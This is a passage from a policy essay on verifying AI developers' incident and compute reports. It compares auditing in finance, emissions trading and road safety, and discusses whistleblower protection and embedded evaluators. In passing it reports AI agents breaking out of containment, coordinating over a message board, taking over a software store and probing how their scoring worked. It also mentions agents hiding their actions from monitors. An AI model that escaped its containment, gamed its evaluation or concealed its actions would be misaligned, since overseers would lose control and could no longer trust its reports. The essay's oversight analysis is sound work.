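The regulator should also compare a company's early statements with its later ones. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true, but the August chronology shows that the decisive alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI also wrote that the models were trying to get test solutions, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had described its first findings as preliminary, and a quick report with some mistakes is more useful than a perfect one two months later.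 But under SB 53, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more but does not have to, and a duty to correct material errors would work better.

### Cruise's false report

The closest precedent for a misleading incident report by an AI company comes from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, described the collision but left out the dragging.

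Cruise had video of the whole event. Its employees tried to play it for officials the next day, but internet problems interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned what had happened from another government agency. It then obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

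Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with the Justice Department and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, but the business lost much more. Its chief executive resigned, it cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the false report was at most part of the reason.

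Two agencies discovered the omission because they compared notes and one of them obtained the original recording. AI regulators could do the same. From 2027, a developer with a reportable incident will generally have to file reports in California, New York and Illinois, and officials could compare them. However, SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its Legislature and Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may not include agencies in other states.

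### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator needs other sources to find incidents that developers did not report. One source is the public, since anyone can submit an incident through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, although the office is required to review only developers' reports. Another source is public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news reports. If an incident appears in a database but not in the state's files, the regulator has a reason to contact the developer.

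The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose developers have reported 40 incidents, a public database lists 30 for the same period under the same definition, and 12 are on both lists. The developers' reports include 12 of the database's 30 incidents, or 40%. If they also include 40% of all incidents, the total is:

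40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, and an estimated 42 more are missing from both, which makes about 100 in total. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the 95% range for the total is about 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. This assumption is often wrong, because journalists write about conspicuous incidents, which developers also find hard to leave out of their reports. In the following example, the two lists have the same totals as before, but the true number of incidents is 140.

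| Type of incident | True number | Reported by developers | In the database | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | **140** | **40** | **30** | **12** |

The simple formula still gives 100, so it misses 40 incidents. Calculating each type separately gives the correct figures, 40 and 100. But the second figure depends on just two matches, and a third would have reduced it from 100 to 67.

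Dependence can also push the estimate up. If companies that report privately persuade victims not to speak to journalists, the lists will overlap too little. With 6 matches instead of 12, the formula would give 200. Failing to recognize the same incident on both lists has the same effect. The annual summaries that California will publish from 2027 will give outside researchers only anonymized totals, so only the state will be able to match individual incidents.

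The method cannot count some incidents because they have no chance of appearing on an outside list. The June takeover of OpenAI's software store would have been one of these if OpenAI had kept it secret. Evaluators embedded in a company might learn of such an incident, but the most likely source is an employee.

### Employees who report their own company

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials, according to Quinn Emanuel. At OpenAI, an internal team saw in May that agents were using the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand its significance.

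Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of information about unreported incidents. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that the company did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

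Those percentages cover only frauds that somebody found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same three economists, estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light. The estimate is based on companies that faced extra scrutiny after their auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002.

Exposing a company is risky for an employee. In 82% of the cases in the 2010 study where the employee's identity was known, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to make employees more willing to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive part of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such claims are common, and 14% in industries where they are not available, though health care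 may differ in other ways.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It offers no reward for reporting. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee every month what it has done about the report.

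The main criticism is that too few people qualify for whistleblower protection. The California Legislature defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintained OpenAI's software store and noticed the agents' messages might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

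Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That may not protect an employee who revealed an incident like the Hugging Face breach, because if the company had no duty to report the breach, revealing it would not have exposed a violation of SB 53. SB 53's list of who can receive protected reports also leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' incident reports. Legislators could fix much of this by protecting everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and by protecting reports of serious incidents even if the developer did not have to disclose them.

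### Whether penalties teach companies not to look

A company that expects punishment for every incident it reports may stop looking for them. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If an assessment triggers a duty to report but the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

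METR's investigators felt this pressure too. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Events after the Hugging Face breach only partly support the objection. According to Constantin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, so one company's openness may have encouraged others. But the companies were not responding to a legal duty, and they might have disclosed less if each disclosure had led to a fine.

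Regulators can discourage concealment by punishing it more severely than the incident itself. NHTSA and the Justice Department penalized Cruise for what it left out of its reports, not for the collision. Regulators can also encourage reporting by waiving penalties, as they do in aviation. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly protect developers that promptly report near misses, while keeping full penalties for falsifying reports or destroying logs.

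If companies can still save money by not monitoring their models, the law needs minimum monitoring standards as well as leniency. Regulators also need ways to test the monitoring, such as comparing incident rates across companies. Suppose developers that run similar tests find two serious incidents per million hours of agent activity. A developer with the same rate would have only about a 2% chance of finding none in two million hours. Better containment could explain a report of zero, but the regulator should ask to see the monitoring system.

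It could also stage harmless incidents without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 14 of 20, its detection rate would be about 70%. A developer that had reported 21 real incidents would then probably have had about 30, assuming that real ones are as easy to notice as staged ones. Agents that try to hide their actions would be harder to notice, so the true number could be higher.

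## Independent auditors in finance and in AI

A regulator can leave some of these checks to private auditors. Governments have long relied on such auditors to check company accounts, and several AI laws and bills would have them check AI developers too. Financial auditing offers a tested method, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which is a persistent weakness.

### How a financial audit works

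Financial auditors follow a standard sequence of steps that would also work for a compute report. The hypothetical Kestrel model is a useful test case because its developer reported 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 4% below the American threshold.

The auditor starts with management's assertions, the claims implied by a figure, each of which needs its own test. A company that reports $10 million of stock asserts that the goods exist, that it owns them, that the list is complete and that the valuation is right. Kestrel's developer asserts that the listed training runs took place, that none is missing, that the arithmetic is correct and that nobody labelled training as something else.

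The auditor then assesses which assertions are most likely to be false. Auditing standards presume a risk of fraud in revenue, which managers often want to overstate. Kestrel's developer would gain by underreporting compute, so its auditor should spend the most time looking for unreported runs.

The auditor next sets materiality. For company accounts, a common starting point is 5% of profit before tax. Auditors then work to a stricter limit, often 50% to 75% of that amount, to leave room for errors their tests miss. An error of 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP would take Kestrel to the threshold. If the auditor set its stricter limit at 75% of that, it would become concerned once the errors it found added up to 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3% of the reported total.

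The auditor also tests the company's controls, the procedures that are supposed to prevent mistakes, such as requiring two signatures for a large payment. If the controls work, the auditor can examine fewer transactions. Kestrel's auditor could test a control by starting an unlabelled job on the cluster and checking whether it appears in the compute records. But senior managers can order staff to bypass controls, so auditors also look for unusual entries, such as a large manual adjustment just before a report is due.

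Because auditors cannot examine everything, they take samples, using the same probability formula as for repeated training segments. They often sample dollars instead of invoices, so larger invoices are more likely to be picked. Kestrel's auditor should likewise sample chip-hours instead of jobs. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 jobs and mislabelled one that used 5% of all the chip-hours. A random sample of 60 jobs would have a 0.6% chance of including it, but a random sample of 60 chip-hours would have a 95% chance.

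A financial auditor asks outsiders to confirm important figures. For example, it writes to the company's bank, which replies directly to the auditor. Kestrel's auditor could do the same with a cloud provider or an electricity company.

Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. A "clean" opinion gives reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. In a qualified opinion the auditor names an exception, and in an adverse opinion it warns that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor that could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion. If Kestrel's developer had lost two weeks of logs, its auditor might qualify the opinion. If the developer refused to let the auditor contact its cloud provider, a disclaimer would be more appropriate.

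The same steps apply to a developer's incident reports:

| Step | Example for incident reports |
|---|---|
| Assertions | The developer reported every incident that qualified, with the right dates and severity |
| Risk assessment | Staff may have classified a serious incident as a minor one |
| Materiality | One missing incident matters if the law required a report |
| Tests of controls | Check whether alerts reach someone with authority to stop a test |
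| Sampling | Pick closed alerts at random and read the logs behind them |
| Confirmation | Ask the affected companies what they saw |
| Opinion | State whether the reports are complete, and name any records the developer withheld |

### How often financial audits fall short

Auditors often sign opinions without doing enough work to support them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Among the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

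These rates probably overstate the problem in a typical audit, because inspectors often choose which audits to review based on risk. An auditor can also skip a test and still sign off on accurate accounts. But financial auditors have detailed standards and know that an inspector may review their files, while AI auditors mostly have no such standards or inspections.

The case of the German payments company Wirecard shows how much harm an auditor can do by skipping one test. The accounting firm EY gave Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines, but both said the documents showing this were false. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY did not check directly with a Singapore bank where Wirecard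 claimed to hold up to €1 billion, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

EY said that Wirecard had deceived it with an elaborate fraud, but auditors ask third parties for confirmations precisely because a company may supply false documents. An AI auditor would make the same mistake as EY if it accepted a cloud provider's invoices from the developer's finance department instead of getting them directly from the provider.

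### The Gujarat experiment

Most failed audits do not show whether the auditor would have done better if it had worked for, or been paid by, someone else. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested this.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2009 and 2010, researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for 233 plants chosen at random from a group of 473. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

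The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then back-checked a random sample of plants by repeating the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that reporting improved because the incentives changed, not because the researchers had found more honest auditors.

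The plants with the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of this size would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile. The plants with the highest readings made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them.

The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the results do not show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. Back-checks were also fairly easy in Gujarat, because an engineer could return to the same chimney a few days later. A training run cannot be measured again after it ends, so someone checking an AI auditor's work would need saved logs and copies of the model.

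### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine the whole organisation.

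Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which would require auditors to have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A level 1 auditor could find an error in Kestrel's calculation but could not rule out forged logs.

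The levels could stop a developer from presenting a brief review as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, since a developer can change a model within days. They recommend a nonprofit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect AI auditors and revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have useful experience, but their organisations would gain business if audits became compulsory.

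### Which audits the law would require

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California may follow with the Assure Act, proposed in its legislature in December 2026. The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

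The bill would create two kinds of audit. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would need an annual compliance audit if it had also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

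Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to send a new report within seven days.

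Both kinds of auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, which for a compliance audit could include limits on taking notes or copying documents. A licensed verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access. The developer could redact the public version of the verifier's report, but federal officials or participating state attorneys general could ask the department to review redactions they considered too broad.

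The developer would still choose its auditors, and the word "retain" in the bill suggests that the developer would also pay the licensed verifier. The department could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, similar to a Gujarat back-check, although the bill does not require the department to pick cases at random.

The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verifiers from liability for a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would remove the threat of lawsuits, which financial auditors face from investors. The threat of losing a licence would partly replace it. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the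 problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

These audits would mainly examine safety practices, and the bill does not specifically require either kind of auditor to check a developer's training compute. A developer whose undercount put it below 10^26 operations would also escape the audits. To close this gap, a regulator could require an audit of the compute total for any model above, say, 5 × 10^25 operations.

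### What evaluators could see at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have started to let outside evaluators in without waiting for these laws. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

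On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. It explained that evaluators could examine information too sensitive to publish, including details of compute and training. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

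METR assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including training compute. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

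Anthropic said it made redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, to show readers where evidence was missing as a result.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report revealed a difference from the public version. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's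 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review shows why an auditor should examine both a conclusion and the evidence behind it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and poorly designed to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so that the criticism would stay on record after Anthropic fixed the report.

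These reviews mostly assumed that the developer was acting in good faith. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, but it acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are broader than METR's six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI still decides which organisations to admit and what to remove from their reports.

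Both companies had publicly supported giving evaluators editorial freedom, but in private they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but the first might discourage staff from speaking openly and the second would make it harder to compare developers.

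### Experiments on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from having access to the inside of a model, asking it more questions, and using more computing power to analyze the answers. They used small neural networks as simulated auditors.

The experiment most relevant to false reports used 1,500 small classifiers, each of which took five numbers and returned yes or no. When the auditor sent an input, a dishonest developer could return the classifier's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute to be as similar as possible to the original input while producing the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The auditor then had to tell manipulated answers from honest ones.

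Each auditor's score was its AUROC, the probability that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of how many questions they asked or how much computing power they had.

Seeing the numerical score behind each answer raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. Asking more questions helped the auditors that could see inside the classifier, up to about 100 per classifier.

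An average of 0.69 is still far from reliable. The auditors also learned from labelled examples of manipulation, which a real auditor probably would not have. The developer in the experiment did not fake the internal readings, though faking them would be harder than swapping a yes for a no. The results are therefore better evidence that access matters than of how well an audit of a frontier model would work.

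Deeper access helped much less when the auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average answers for two groups of people, because the answers already contained the necessary information. Asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

In a third experiment, auditors looked for lies by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They achieved an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. However, auditors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had.

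An auditor checking an AI developer's user count can reduce uncertainty by examining more accounts, but only if the records are genuine. If the developer has replaced the records, the auditor has to see the system that produced the originals, for example through direct access to the software that assigns jobs to chips.

### Who should choose and pay

Embedded evaluators can more easily get this kind of access. They can also talk to engineers and notice when a system is missing from the documents. Outside auditors depend more on what the developer sends them, but they can more easily work for several clients and compare them.

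The main objection to embedded evaluators is that they may become too close to the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators have also been criticised for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many supporters in AI safety.

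METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But a regulator cannot know what a more distant evaluator would have said, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to return even if it refuses payment. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, yet even they can become deferential, as staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told the finance professor David Beim in a 2009 review.

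The regulator should therefore choose the auditors, set their fees, and fund those fees through a levy on developers. For a compute report, an embedded team could examine the records and a separate outside team could repeat a random sample of its work. If the embedded team had invented ten findings and the outside team rechecked one finding in five, the outside team would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the invented findings.

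At first, random assignment would work less well than it did in Gujarat, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and several of them already work with the leading developers. Until more organisations are qualified, the regulator could pick an auditor without a conflict of interest and replace it every few years. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. These rules would matter even if the regulator made every appointment, because an auditor's employee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to please it.

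Letting a government agency choose the auditor would create a different risk, because a politically controlled agency could assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to a critic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same department would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. Choosing the auditor by public lottery would make such abuse harder, as would sending each report to several state attorneys general at the same time as the federal government.

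## How greenhouse-gas reports are verified

Emissions reporting is a closer model than financial auditing for checking training compute, because companies usually calculate their own emissions. A power station calculates its carbon dioxide (CO2) from the fuel it burned, much as an AI developer calculates the number of operations in a training run from chip-hours or tokens. European regulators approve each plant's method in advance, and a private verifier then checks the result. In the United States, a company representative certifies the figures and the regulator uses software to check them for errors.

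### The EU Emissions Trading System

Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, a power station or factory must hand over one allowance for every tonne of CO2 it emits. Companies trade these allowances, so a plant saves money on every tonne it leaves out of its report.

The operator first writes a monitoring plan that sets out which meters it will read, how it will sample and test its fuel, which formulas it will use and how it will protect its records from manipulation. According to the European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), the national authority must approve the plan before the operator uses it, and must approve any significant change. The verifier later checks the plant's report against this plan.

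Most plants use a standard formula:

**emissions = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor**

The emission factor is the CO2 released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that actually burns. Suppose a power station burns 200,000 tonnes of natural gas. The gas contains 48 gigajoules of energy per tonne and releases 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per thousand gigajoules, so if all the carbon burns, the plant emits about 539,000 tonnes of CO2. A steelworks, where much of the carbon leaves in the product, can calculate its emissions by subtracting outgoing carbon from incoming carbon. This is similar to the monthly balance for a data centre's chips.

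The regulation sets accuracy tiers for each input. For the quantity of fuel, the lowest tier allows an uncertainty of 7.5% and the highest 1.5%. For the emission factor, an operator on the lowest tier can use a standard published value, while the highest tier generally requires laboratory tests of the fuel. Large plants normally have to use the highest tiers. To use a lower tier, an operator has to show that the higher one is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. If even the lowest tier is unworkable for one of its main fuels, the operator can propose its own method, but must show every year that the uncertainty for the whole plant is below 7.5%, 5% or 2.5%, depending on the plant's size.

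After the year ends, an accredited verifier visits the plant, traces a sample of the figures back to meter readings and invoices, and checks whether the report omits any fuels. The verifier must reach reasonable assurance that the report contains no material misstatement. The materiality limit is 5% of total emissions for most plants and 2% for those emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year. For the gas plant, 2% is about 10,800 tonnes, worth roughly €750,000 at €70 per allowance. The operator must correct every error the verifier finds, including small ones. Uncertainty that the approved tier allows does not count as an error.

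The operator must submit the verified report by 31 March and hand over its allowances by 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The authority may inspect the plant and recheck reports that a verifier has approved. If the operator files no report, or files one that the verifier does not approve, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, which in practice is high, so the operator gains nothing by not reporting.

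The European Commission is much less strict about AI, where it accepts a 30% margin on training-compute estimates.

### The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected annual emissions reports since 2011. About 8,200 large emitters must file them (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). For most industrial sites, the reporting threshold is 25,000 tonnes of CO2 or the equivalent in other gases (J. J. Keller, *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline*, 2026).

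When the EPA designed the programme, it considered requiring independent verifiers but decided against it, partly because of the cost. Instead, a representative of each facility certifies under penalty of law that the report is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The reporting software checks for missing entries and implausible values before the company submits the report. The EPA then compares the figures with those from earlier years and similar facilities, and its staff ask about anything unusual.

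| Step | EU ETS | US programme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year starts | The authority approves the plant's monitoring plan | The company writes a plan and keeps it on file |
| Measurement | Accuracy tiers, stricter for larger plants | Methods set out in the federal rule |
| Responsibility for the figures | The operator, with an accredited verifier's opinion | The company's representative, under penalty of law |
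| Checks | The verifier, then the authority's spot checks and inspections | Software, then questions from EPA staff |
| Direct cost of reporting more | The plant needs more allowances | Usually none |

The American system is cheaper, and its software can compare thousands of facilities at once. The software is good at catching misplaced decimal points and missing units. But if a company leaves out the same emissions source every year, the software won't flag it because the trend looks normal. California's own emissions programme does require larger emitters to have their reports independently verified.

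The federal programme may not survive in its current form. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) describes a September 2025 proposal to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of source. The proposal would also suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034, according to the EPA's list of rule changes. In February 2026 the agency moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October. Chemnick reported that the agency said it would finalize the repeal by then. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* later described the programme's future as still uncertain.

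Beveridge & Diamond noted that many industry commenters on the proposal argued for keeping at least part of the programme. In August, *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reported that the oil and gas industry was trying to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal system it relies on.

### Measuring methane from the air

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. It escapes from wells, pipelines and processing plants, so a company cannot calculate its methane emissions from the fuel it burned. Companies and governments have traditionally estimated these emissions by counting pieces of equipment and multiplying each count by an average leak rate. Aircraft and satellites can detect methane, so researchers can compare the official totals with independent measurements.

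Evan Sherwin and colleagues estimated methane emissions using about a million aerial measurements of wells, pipelines and other facilities in six US regions, and a simulation to add leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. Stanford University's *Methane emissions from U.S. oil and gas operations* (2024) reports that an average of about 3% of the gas produced in these regions escaped, while the federal government's nationwide estimate was about 1%. The rate varied from just under 1% to 9.6%. In the regions surveyed in Pennsylvania and Colorado, the measurements were at or below the EPA's estimates. Sherwin told KQED that the highest rates were mostly in places that mainly produce oil.

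These are the results as first published. The team has since issued a correction, along with *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*.

MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, used a jet flying at about 12 kilometres to survey areas that produce 70% of US onshore oil and gas. They estimated that oil and gas operations there emitted 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, or 1.6% of the gas produced. The EPA's official estimates for the same areas were 1.6 million tonnes and 0.4%.

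The nearly fivefold gap in these areas implies a smaller gap in the national total. The EPA attributes another 6.1 million tonnes to the rest of the country's onshore industry, which produces only 30% of the oil and gas. If that figure is right, the national total is about 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the EPA's 7.7 million. MacKay and colleagues think that some of the gap in the surveyed areas comes from average leak rates that do not fit every region. Their own estimate also has limits, because each flight lasted about two hours in daytime, some regions had only one flight, and the measurements were from 2023 while the EPA's figures were for 2020.

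Averages also miss the few sites that leak far more than the rest. Stanford University reports that in four of the six regions, fewer than 2% of emitters caused 50% to 80% of emissions. A scientist outside the study told the Associated Press (2024) that most official accounting ignores these "super-emitters".

Suppose 990 sites each leak 1 kilogram an hour and another ten each leak 100. Together they leak 1,990 kilograms an hour. If a regulator measures 30 sites at random to set an average leak rate, it has a 74% chance of missing all ten large leaks. In that case, it would set the average at 1 kilogram an hour and calculate a total of 1,000, about half the real total.

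Every company in this example could apply the official average correctly, and every verifier could truthfully confirm this. The aerial studies show that thousands of careful reports can still add up to the wrong total when they all use the same flawed method. They do not prove that companies filed false reports, partly because they compared their measurements with the EPA's national inventory, which is the agency's own estimate and only partly based on company reports. According to MacKay and colleagues, Canada has started to include atmospheric measurements in its official inventory, which has greatly reduced the gap there.

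### China's fake coal samples

China opened its national carbon market in July 2021, starting with power stations. China Daily explained that a plant has to buy allowances if it emits more CO2 per unit of electricity than a benchmark, so it saves money by reporting lower emissions. Between October and December that year, the environment ministry sent out 31 teams to check emissions reports.

In March 2022 the ministry named four firms that had helped power companies to prepare or verify their reports. S&P Global (2022) describes the accusations, which differed from firm to firm:

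- **Zhongtan Nengtou**, a consultancy, forged coal test reports. It knew that some clients had not kept their monthly coal samples from 2019 and 2020, and advised them to prepare fake ones. Its contracts promised to turn a shortage of allowances into a profit.
- **SinoCarbon**, a verifier, submitted reports signed by people who had not done the checking, and ignored obvious problems such as fraudulent tests.
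- **Qingdao Xinuo**, also a verifier, mostly walked around the sites taking pictures. It claimed to have checked original coal records that did not exist.
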